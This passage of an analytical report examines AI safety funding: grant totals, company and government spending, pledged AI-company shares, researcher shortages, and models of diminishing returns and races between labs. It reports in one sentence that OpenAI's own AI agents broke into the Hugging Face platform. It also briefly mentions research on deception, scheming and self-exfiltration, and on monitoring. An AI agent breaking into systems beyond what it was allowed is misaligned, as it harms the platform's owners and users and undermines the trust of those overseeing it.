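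Money for other causes matters more, because Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic account for nearly three quarters of the 2026 total, and all three figures include money for work outside AI safety. If a quarter of their money went to other causes, the total would be about $1.5 billion. A stricter definition can lower the total much further. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Pierre Chuzeville, 2026) starts its model of future funding from $220 million in 2025, well under half of Manifund's total for that year.

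The 2026 column also consists largely of plans. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed about $287 million of grants for the year in the two funds that Manifund counts. Those lists omit some large awards, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might not be trustworthy. Even if every omitted grant that Manifund names belongs to 2026, the listed and omitted grants add up to a little over half of the expected $1 billion. Manifund also notes that the OpenAI Foundation still hadn't published a list of the AI grants it called nearly final in June. Longview's $200 million was a target on a web page that it has since taken down.

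### What governments and companies spend

Manifund's list covers grantmakers, so these totals leave out what governments spend on their own staff and laboratories. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. Some of that money comes from philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so not all of it is public spending.

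The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the British institute's American counterpart, is working with the science foundation and the military research agency DARPA on AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's research on interpreting and controlling AI.

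None of the totals above includes the current annual budgets of the British institute, CAISI or the EU AI Office, which oversees the European Union's AI law. The three bodies had about 135 people working on safety, according to a September 2025 count. At an assumed $300,000 each for pay and overheads, the missing staff costs would be roughly $40 million a year, or 2% of the 2026 total. Computing and research grants would add to that, especially at the British institute, which spends money on both.

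Companies' spending on safety is a bigger gap in the data. Under accounting rules, listed companies must report their research and development costs, but not how much of the research concerns safety. Anthropic's 2026 securities filing shows how many shares the company has set aside for charity and on what terms, but this doesn't tell investors how much it spends on safety. Even a willing company would find it hard to separate out that spending, because safety work and capability work overlap.

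The support that companies announce goes mostly to outsiders, and the sums are usually small. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, has committed $5 million. An exception is the chipmaker Nvidia, which in October 2026 committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Donors partly set the price of the computing they donate, and may be able to provide it for less than customers pay.

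Outsiders can estimate the cost of company safety teams from their size. The September 2025 count found about 90 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined. At $600,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $54 million a year. This is probably far too low, because the count relied on public information and the estimate leaves out most of the computing that researchers use. If the teams were five times as large and spent as much on computing as on staff, the cost would be $540 million, about as much as all the grants in Manifund's list for 2025. The companies could therefore account for anywhere from a small share to about half of the field's spending.

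### Safety spending compared with AI investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $376.1 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and another $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. *How much money is going into AI*, a page on the news site AIAIAI.FYI, adds up these figures from company filings. If the four companies keep spending at their third-quarter pace, the total for 2026 will be about $699 billion.

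The $1.85 billion of safety grants is 0.27% of that sum, or $1 for every $377. In 2025 it was about $1 for every $664. The share rose because expected safety giving more than tripled while the companies' investment didn't quite double. Private investors also put $211 billion into AI companies in 2025 and are on course to put in about $590 billion in 2026. Including this money makes the 2026 ratio about $1 for every $700, but it counts some dollars twice, because AI companies spend much of their investors' money on renting the same data centres.

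Uncounted safety spending could not close this gap. Even if actual safety spending were ten times Manifund's total, it would be 2.6% of the four companies' capital spending.

This ratio still has no correct value, because researchers cost far less than chips. At $600,000 per person, $1.85 billion would pay for about 3,000 researchers and $699 billion for more than a million, but most of the $699 billion buys chips, buildings and power equipment. Much of this equipment will serve customers rather than help to build more powerful models. Some of it is unrelated to AI, since companies don't separate AI from other data-centre work in their filings. Part of the investment also supports safety work, because safety researchers at these companies use some of the chips.

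Some people think spending on AI safety should be compared with safety spending in other dangerous industries. In *专访张宏江* (程, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said that spending on AI safety research is far from enough. He recalled a Berkeley professor asking a meeting in Oxford what share of research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. The interviewer guessed 95%, and Zhang agreed that nuclear plants cannot be allowed to fail.

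The 95% figure is a guess, and the nuclear industry had decades to learn how reactors fail before it arrived at its present research priorities. Still, the comparison suggests that safety need not take a tiny share of a technology's research budget. In an industry where one accident can do damage for decades, most of the research may reasonably concern safety. Whether AI is such an industry depends on the risk estimates in the last section, which this ratio does not change.

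### Staff

Counting people avoids the problem of expensive chips. In 2022, about 400 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one) worked on AI safety, 300 of them on technical research and 100 on policy and other non-technical work. The September 2025 count put the total at about 1,100, with 620 in technical research at 68 organisations and 489 in non-technical work at 45.

Its compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many staff they had. For some broader institutes, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. This method finds people whose employers describe themselves as safety organisations, so it misses a university researcher who divides her time between making models more accurate and making them safer, as well as many people who do safety work under another name.

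Readers soon pointed out errors in the count. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, not the 10 listed, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre suggested an error in the other direction, estimating that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant risks. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice. Overall, the count is probably too low, because academic and Chinese research is large and the double entry adds at most 40 people.

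Funding figures also suggest that the 2025 count was too low. It included about 860 people who worked outside governments and the large AI companies. That year's $566 million in grants comes to about $660,000 for each of them, well above what most non-profits spend per employee. Some of the money went to computing, scholarships and future years' budgets, but some probably paid for people the count missed.

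The rise from 400 to 1,100 overstates how fast the field grew. Organisations founded before 2022 employed about half of the 489 non-technical staff in 2025. Some of them had expanded since 2022, but together they probably already employed more than the 100 non-technical staff counted that year. The 2025 count evidently included kinds of work that the earlier one left out. The trend line for technical staff, which applies the 2025 list of organisations to earlier years, shows growth of 21% a year, enough to double the number in a little under four years. At that rate, there would have been about 750 technical staff in late 2026.

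Even if the count missed two people for every one it found, only about 3,300 people worked on AI safety in 2025. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

### Publications

Safety work made up about 2% of AI publications from 2017 to 2022, according to an older count. That is more than seven times safety's share in the money comparison for 2026. The years differ, but a larger share of papers than of money is what one would expect if AI companies spend mostly on equipment and safety organisations mostly on people.

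The 2% depends heavily on which papers count as safety research. A broad definition would include a paper on making image recognition work in fog, because it is about reliability, but few people worried about extinction would consider it relevant. Companies also publish little about their most advanced capability work, since they have commercial reasons to keep it secret. If safety researchers publish a larger part of their work than capability researchers do, their share of papers is larger than their share of research.

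The period ended as ChatGPT appeared, before most of today's money reached the field. Since then both safety papers and other AI papers have multiplied, so safety's share could have risen or fallen. More researchers now identify with the subject. On Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, 45 people listed AI governance as an interest in 2022, and more than 300 did in 2025. More than 200 listed AI safety by the start of 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, and someone who adds one may be doing the same research as before.

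### Money promised from AI shares

Far larger sums may follow, because many shareholders in AI companies say they intend to give their shares away. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the wealth of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, gave a similar figure of about $40 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger made his estimate conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

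In November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The table shows what the company's charitable promises were worth on 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64.

| Promise | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Holds 5% of the company's shares; Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable for grants |
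| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $49 billion | The company adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Not legally binding; the founders may have to hold the shares for up to a year |

Together these come to about $262 billion, but some are firmer than others. Anthropic has already moved shares into the Public Benefit Fund. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that figures the company gave prospective investors show a large non-cash expense for charity. Its seven founders have only pledged to give, and the securities filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have not decided when to give, how much or to whom.

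Even shares an employee has given away may take years to reach a working charity. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that let them claim a tax deduction now and choose the charities later. The law sets no minimum annual payout from these funds. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects the new donors to move faster than earlier ones, because many think AI will soon bring great danger or great change.

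Ransohoff and Berger estimated donations to all causes, so none of these sums is a forecast for AI safety. Several causes have a strong claim on these donors. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work influences many of them, sees their donations as a chance to reduce extreme poverty. Anthropic's recent commitments include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $150 million to place early-career workers at non-profits and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Of these, only the gift to Public First Action is close to the work that the safety estimates are meant to count.

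How donors divide their money between causes could therefore matter more than the share price. Suppose donors pay out 5% of the $262 billion each year. If a fifth of that goes to AI safety, the field receives $2.6 billion a year, more than the total Manifund expects for 2026. If a fiftieth does, the field receives $262 million. Coefficient Giving's record supports a range of assumptions. AI safety received about 12% of its grants in its first years. In 2025, the two funds that Manifund counts received about 40% of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes.

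Chuzeville estimated how much money from shares in AI companies could reach safety grants. In his main scenario, $6.84 billion a year becomes available for strict AI safety from 2028, up from $410 million in 2027. Nearly all the increase comes from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. He presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and the result is very sensitive to his inputs. If Anthropic's founders owned one percentage point more of the company than he assumes, annual safety funding would rise by $326 million, about one and a half times his figure for the entire field in 2025. Whether the field could use that much money well is a separate question.

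### The charge that safety groups have too much money

Some critics think the field already has too much money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and media researcher, has mapped hundreds of groups that warn about existential risk from AI, many of which favour strict regulation. She traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a few rich donors, mainly Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried. She calls this an "inflated ecosystem" built from the top down, without a popular movement behind it. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used her research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

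Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it values technological progress and supports non-partisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the groups on the map share language but do not necessarily coordinate. He added that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

Weiss-Blatt is right that funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the grants in Manifund's figures for 2025. Her total was, if anything, too low, since Manifund's database of grants, which goes back to 2007, lists $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders. But this concentration doesn't show that the field receives too much money, because a few donors would also supply most of the money if governments and other foundations were neglecting the problem.

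A critic would need to show that the work is over-funded with evidence that it is worth less than it costs, either because the danger is slight or because the groups do nothing to reduce it. Sacks's complaint is closer to a third possibility, that the money does harm by turning the public against a useful technology. That would be a reason to object to some campaigns, but not to a laboratory that tests whether models follow instructions, which counts of safety spending also include.

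The largest figure in this debate comes from Bull Moose Project, a political group. Its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic that has spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. About 86% of the total has therefore not yet been spent. The report also combines charity with political giving and covers various causes it calls left-of-centre. When the New York Post used the figures in an article about "AI doomerism", a commentator in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the result "deceptive". As a measure of spending on AI safety, $43 billion is about twelve times the total in Manifund's database.

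### Dependence on AI wealth

Another difficulty is that donors whose money comes from AI companies' shares may lose money if the scrutiny they pay for succeeds. A finding that a company's model is dangerous could delay a product, invite regulation and lower the share price, leaving donors who hold the shares with less to give. Stan writes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which expects to advise and work with more donors whose wealth comes from AI.

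SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, is a more direct case. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its main funder is Tallinn, who led an early $124 million investment in Anthropic and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. In medicine, an institute that evaluated a drug with money from an early investor in the drug's maker would have to disclose the connection.

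There is little sign that the money has made SaferAI lenient, as it has lowered its ratings three times. Tallinn's other giving also works against his financial interest, because he supports efforts to restrict AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could reduce the value of an AI company. But a donor can influence research without interfering. A researcher who hopes for a grant or a job may choose a less awkward question, and outsiders would not know that she had dropped the other one.

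Some funders have tried to reduce the conflict. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so they would not profit from it. Coefficient Giving says that by default it will donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its AI policy work free of any financial interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Moving shares to a non-profit removes personal gain, but if the non-profit keeps them, the sum available for grants still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Giving the shares to a malaria charity means the AI programme's funds no longer depend on them.

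Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no comparable separation so far. The company owns it and has not yet published full details of how it will be governed. Under the current terms, Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. A charity that relied on the fund would have a reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise.

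The other problem is that the value of these pledges is unstable. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the founders' 80% was worth nearly $80 billion in late October 2026, at the price in the last private sale. Less than a month later, it was worth $112 billion at the flotation price. The combined value of the other three promises then fell by $12 billion between 19 and 23 November, about twenty times what Manifund's funders gave in all of 2025.

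The field has lost a major donor before. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November, and many groups had to return donations from the preceding months.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks how likely a comparable shock is now, such as a fall of about 80% in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, such a fall would force several funders to cut their grants at the same time.

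An 80% fall would reduce Anthropic's promised $262 billion to about $52 billion. If the donors kept their pledges, that would still be 28 times the giving Manifund expects for 2026. But the founders can withdraw their pledges, and would have the most reason to do so after losing most of their wealth. The safety groups that had expanded in expectation of the money would suffer first.

One of the people Chen consulted thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less useful if AI progress had slowed. This makes some sense, since a slowdown would give researchers more time. But the argument would not apply if share prices fell for a reason unrelated to progress, such as a price war or a government favouring a rival company. Even a real slowdown might last only a few years, and a research group that laid off its staff during that time could not quickly reassemble its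 team.

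## Whether more money and people would reduce the risk

To show that AI safety is short of money, someone has to show what another dollar or researcher would achieve. The $1.85 billion that grantmakers expect to give in 2026 is a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI, but a small budget can still be large enough. Perpetual-motion machines, for example, get almost no funding and should get none, because no amount of money would make one work.

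### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often compare problems by combining neglectedness with two other measures, scale and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem people would solve if they raised the resources devoted to it by a given percentage. Defined this way, the three multiply to give the value of one more dollar:

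The good done per extra dollar is the product of three ratios: the good done per share of the problem solved, the share of the problem solved per percentage rise in resources, and the percentage rise in resources per extra dollar.

The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. The last factor, neglectedness, depends only on the size of the field. An extra $1 million increases funding by 1% in a $100 million field and by 0.1% in a $1 billion field.

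People who use the framework commonly assume that tractability stays the same as a field grows. Returns are then logarithmic, so every doubling of the budget solves the same share of the problem, and the next million dollars buys a tenth as much in the $1 billion field as in the $100 million one. AI safety funding was $1.75 million in 2014 and has doubled about ten times since. If tractability has stayed the same, the next $1.85 billion would achieve only as much as another $1.75 million would have in 2014.

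That is a steep fall, but it doesn't show that the field has enough money. If each doubling of the yearly budget lowers every American's risk of dying by 1 in a million, then at $10 million a life a doubling is worth $3.4 billion to Americans alone. Doubling from $1.85 billion would then be worthwhile, and the best budget would be about $4.9 billion. If each doubling lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million, the best budget is about $490 million, and the field already spends nearly four times that. Nobody knows the effect of a doubling to within a factor of ten.

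The logarithmic assumption also fails when spending is very low or very high. It implies that the first dollars are almost infinitely productive, but a lone researcher without colleagues or equipment may achieve less per dollar than a team of twenty. It also implies that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. Enough doublings would then remove more than the whole risk, so returns must eventually fall faster than the formula allows.

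The problem also changes over time. In 2014 researchers had no advanced systems to experiment on. Research on how to monitor AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) is only a few years old, so earlier spending has not used up its easy discoveries. Finally, the formula treats resources as a single quantity. If a field has plenty of money but few people able to use it, another million dollars will do less than the formula predicts, and another good researcher will do more.

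### Shortages of researchers and grantmakers

Many people in the field think a shortage of talent, not funding, is holding AI safety back. The organisers of a summit on existential risk reported broad agreement on this in their summary of memos written by attendees. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend also answered a survey about the danger and how to divide resources, but it had no direct question about this, so there is no count of how many agreed.

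The survey answers give some indirect support. Respondents could name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Advocacy and policy work ranked near the top. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort against people using AI to seize power, but the group leaned very slightly towards less effort against AI systems seizing power themselves. That lean came mainly from people who expected AI that can do most jobs to arrive after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more effort.

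The memos are more credible because people who work in a field rarely say that it needs something other than money. But critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people mostly from one circle and given them memos by its prominent members to read. Respondents may also have understood the question about resources differently, some as how to divide a fixed budget and others as what to expand.

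Money can help relieve a shortage of talent by paying for training. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving cites MATS, a training programme that began as a side project of some Stanford students. His foundation gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes about 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time on AI safety and security. But MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and some of the people it picks would probably have entered the field without it. Training also takes time, so a donor who doubles the budget cannot double the number of experienced researchers in the same year.

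The field is also short of people to give the money away. By a rough estimate from March 2026, the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they distribute $1.85 billion this year, each will handle $31 million to $62 million on average. A former Coefficient Giving employee recalls that the foundation regularly rejected or delayed plausibly good proposals because nobody had time to assess them.

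More grantmakers would help only if good proposals exist or if grantmakers can bring them about. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmaking staff had held his team back, but that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. The foundation now tries to create them. Its *Project Tailwind*, launched by 2026, is an open call for founders to start ambitious safety initiatives on problems "that no one owns".

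Grants have grown much faster than the workforce. If the number of people working outside the companies and governments grew by 21% in 2026, in line with the trend for technical staff, grants per worker would rise from about $660,000 to about $1.8 million. Some of this money will pay for computing or be spent in later years, and some may not arrive. Individual grants have also become very large. Stan reported that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, about twenty times what the two main institutes spent in 2014.

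Funders now worry about when the money will come as well as how much. Chen listed the chance of an AI crash first among his questions for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026. One person he consulted wanted funders to work out what the new challenge would be after a crash, including whether Chinese companies would also stall. On the logarithmic assumption, if a crash cut safety funding by 80%, each remaining dollar would do five times as much, unless the danger or the opportunities to reduce it had also shrunk.

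The same reasoning favours spending before a boom. In Chuzeville's main scenario, funding grows nearly seventeenfold between 2027 and 2028, so if returns are logarithmic, a dollar spent in 2027 would achieve nearly 17 times as much as one spent a year later. A funder who believed the forecast should therefore spend its reserves now, and fund training heavily so that there are people to hire when the money arrives.

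### What researchers would fund with $10 million

Some evidence comes from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which asked specialists about technical work on AI reliability and security, divided into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, many of whom had written papers on those topics, 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how far they agreed with two statements about each area they knew, an average of about five areas each. The first statement, which measured importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second, which measured tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to rank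 the areas. The table shows the top six and two others that respondents considered important but hard to advance with that sum.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
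| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Finding abilities that earlier tests missed or that models hide | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out of a company's control | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

The exact order means little, because predicting new abilities ranked first on the ratings of only three people for importance and four for tractability. More people rated monitoring agents and finding hidden abilities. O'Brien and colleagues also state that every area in their top 15 averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of the areas they list averaged below 4 on tractability.

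Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both scales. This suggests that good projects were available, though many respondents were in effect judging their own fields. The ratings don't show how much risk the projects would remove. A "measurable" advance in testing for deception might have no effect on the chance of a catastrophe, and the threshold of 100 deaths is far below the scale of the disasters in the last two sections.

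The sums in the survey are also small compared with the grants expected in 2026. Giving each of the top 15 areas $10 million over two years would cost $75 million a year, about 4% of those grants. Funding all 105 areas at that level would cost $525 million a year, less than a third. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the field could use its first few hundred million dollars a year, but it provides almost no evidence on whether increasing annual funding from $2 billion to $4 billion would help.

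The main exception is a group of eight areas, mostly in computer security, that respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey thought important but too hard to tackle with $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years. If they are right, returns in these areas rise with scale at first, and a large budget could achieve things that many small grants could not.

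The answers also don't clearly separate a lack of money from a lack of talent. Of the 31 respondents who favoured research on anticipating dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. A field can be short of researchers because few exist or because companies pay them more. Higher pay at non-profits would help in the second case, but if it only moves safety researchers out of company safety teams, the total amount of safety work stays the same.

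### A model of computing for safety research

Safety researchers also need computing power, and at frontier companies they compete for it with capability researchers and customers. Gan models this competition during an 18-month burst of progress, from AI that can do a programmer's job to AI that beats the best human experts. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger at any moment is

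(danger at the current level of capability) × e^(−S).

Knowledge gained early therefore reduces all the danger that comes later. When safety research gets its usual 5% of the computing, each month's work lowers later danger by about 8%. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing, because it comes from work such as studying models the company already has in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing given to safety, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

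If customers give up 11.5% of their services, the chance of catastrophe can fall from 75% to 51%, but only if safety research gets most of its extra computing early. This plan gives safety research more than a third of the computing at the start and returns it to 5% halfway through the gain in capability. If the company keeps safety's share constant instead, the same loss of services allows a share of just under 15%, and the chance falls only to 58%. If the chance is 5% to begin with, the early plan lowers it to 2.6%. In both cases, the early plan removes about half of the accumulated danger.

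Returns diminish as customers give up more.

| Services customers give up | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 30% |

If a company takes computing for safety research from capability research instead of from customers, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability, but the company also stays at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra learning matters more, and moving a unit of computing from capability research to safety removes 25% more danger than moving a unit from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the longer exposure would matter more, and it would be better to take the computing from customers.

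The delay also makes customers wait longer for the computing that the company will free when the burst ends. If they can use nearly all of it at once, Gan finds that the company loses less by taking computing from them now. If they can't, some should come from capability research as well. Gan would also take computing from capability research if it uses more than about 64% of the company's total, because cutting a large programme by one percentage point causes less delay. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to uses other than paying customers. That figure would favour taking the computing from capability research, but it includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share may be below 64%.

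The model's most important assumed input is the productivity of safety research, which Gan did not measure. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that a stricter safety regime would lower the chance to 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the chance to 40%. Because the model assumes that safety research works well, its results cannot be used as evidence for that claim.

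Other assumptions matter as much. In the baseline, the danger ends when the burst of progress ends, perhaps because highly capable AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe. In a version where the danger continues, a fixed division of computing that takes the same 11.5% from customers leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

The model also covers the regulation of only one company. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a rival country that keeps racing. Even if the leading country gives 25% of its computing to safety and only 5% to capability research, the chance of a global catastrophe is still 41%, and the rival accounts for about three quarters of that risk. More safety research in one country may therefore do little to reduce the danger from another unless that country adopts the findings.

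### Whether safety research makes AI safer

Some money for safety may pay for progress that would have happened anyway. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared dozens of language models on safety tests and general tests of knowledge and reasoning. On many of the safety tests, including a popular one for truthfulness, the more capable models did better. A company could therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing. On other measures, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models were more dangerous.

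A truthful model is still safer than an untruthful one, however it came to be truthful. But if truthfulness improves whenever companies build more capable models, a donor who pays for it removes little risk, and the money would do more good on safety problems that stay the same or get worse as models become more capable. The correlation could also arise because safety researchers invented some of the training methods that newer models use. In that case their work did help, but its effect would not show up in the comparison because every new model benefits. The models in the study are also more than two years old.

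A more serious objection is that safety research speeds up capability work. One respondent to the 2025 survey feared this even of the top-ranked area, research on predicting new abilities, because it would help companies to produce them, which could offset the benefit to safety. Gan tested the effect of such overlap by comparing 13 versions of how safety research might work, assuming a regulator who must decide how to divide computing before knowing which version is true. Among versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing which is true adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Not knowing whether safety work advances capability can add 5.9 points.

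In this model, safety work that also improves products costs customers less, so a regulator who knew about the overlap would buy more safety work, although the overlap also speeds up progress and leaves less time to learn. But a donor gains nothing from better products, and would do better to choose research that companies have little commercial reason to pay for.

Specialists also disagree about whether large parts of the field were worth the effort. The safety researcher Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that one ambitious programme, which tries to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, was "probably pretty bad" for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. Yet testing and applying such methods ranked 13th of 105 areas in the 2025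 survey. If the experts can't agree on the value of past work, their estimates of what the next million dollars would achieve deserve little confidence.

Better measurement would help settle such disputes, but an outside review of one company shows that it is still far off. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a review of that claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

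If METR is right, today's low risk owes little to past spending on safety and may not last as models improve. That strengthens the case for research on detecting bad goals and on monitoring, where there is a clear gap and where the 2025 survey found specialists optimistic. But the same gap makes it hard to show that any of the research is working, because a company can't measure how much its safety team has reduced the danger if it can't tell whether its models have become more dangerous.

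## What companies and governments have reason to do, and what they have done

Even a company that could measure the danger exactly would have reason to spend less on reducing it than a cost-benefit calculation for society as a whole would justify. Most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people who don't own the company, which economists call an externality. One company's safety research also helps its rivals, and a company that slows down to be careful may lose its lead.

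### The part of the loss that a company bears

Suppose an AI company could delay a release for more testing, at a cost of $1 billion in lost sales. The tests would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The delay is worth $10 billion to society, ten times what it costs. If the company would bear 1% of the damage, through lawsuits, lost business and a lower share price, the delay is worth only $100 million to its owners, so a company that considered only its own profits would release the model without the extra testing.

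Such a company spends on safety until the last dollar saves it only a dollar, even though that dollar saves society $100. How far its spending falls short of the best amount for society depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, the company spends 1% of that amount. If returns diminish more slowly, with the risk removed growing as the square root of spending, it spends 0.01%.

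In the worst disasters, a company would bear less than 1% of the harm, because its shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, which is about 0.04% of that. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke, AI executives would themselves die in an extinction, which gives them a reason for care beyond their company's finances. But an executive who weighs only a personal fortune against a small chance of dying still leaves out the deaths of eight billion other people.

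The benefits of safety research also spread beyond the company that pays for it. If a method for monitoring AI agents costs $100 million to develop and would save each of four companies $60 million, it is worth $240 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone. The inventor could keep the method secret or charge for it, but some rivals would then go without, and an accident at one of them could hurt the inventor too.

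### How a race rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

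A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

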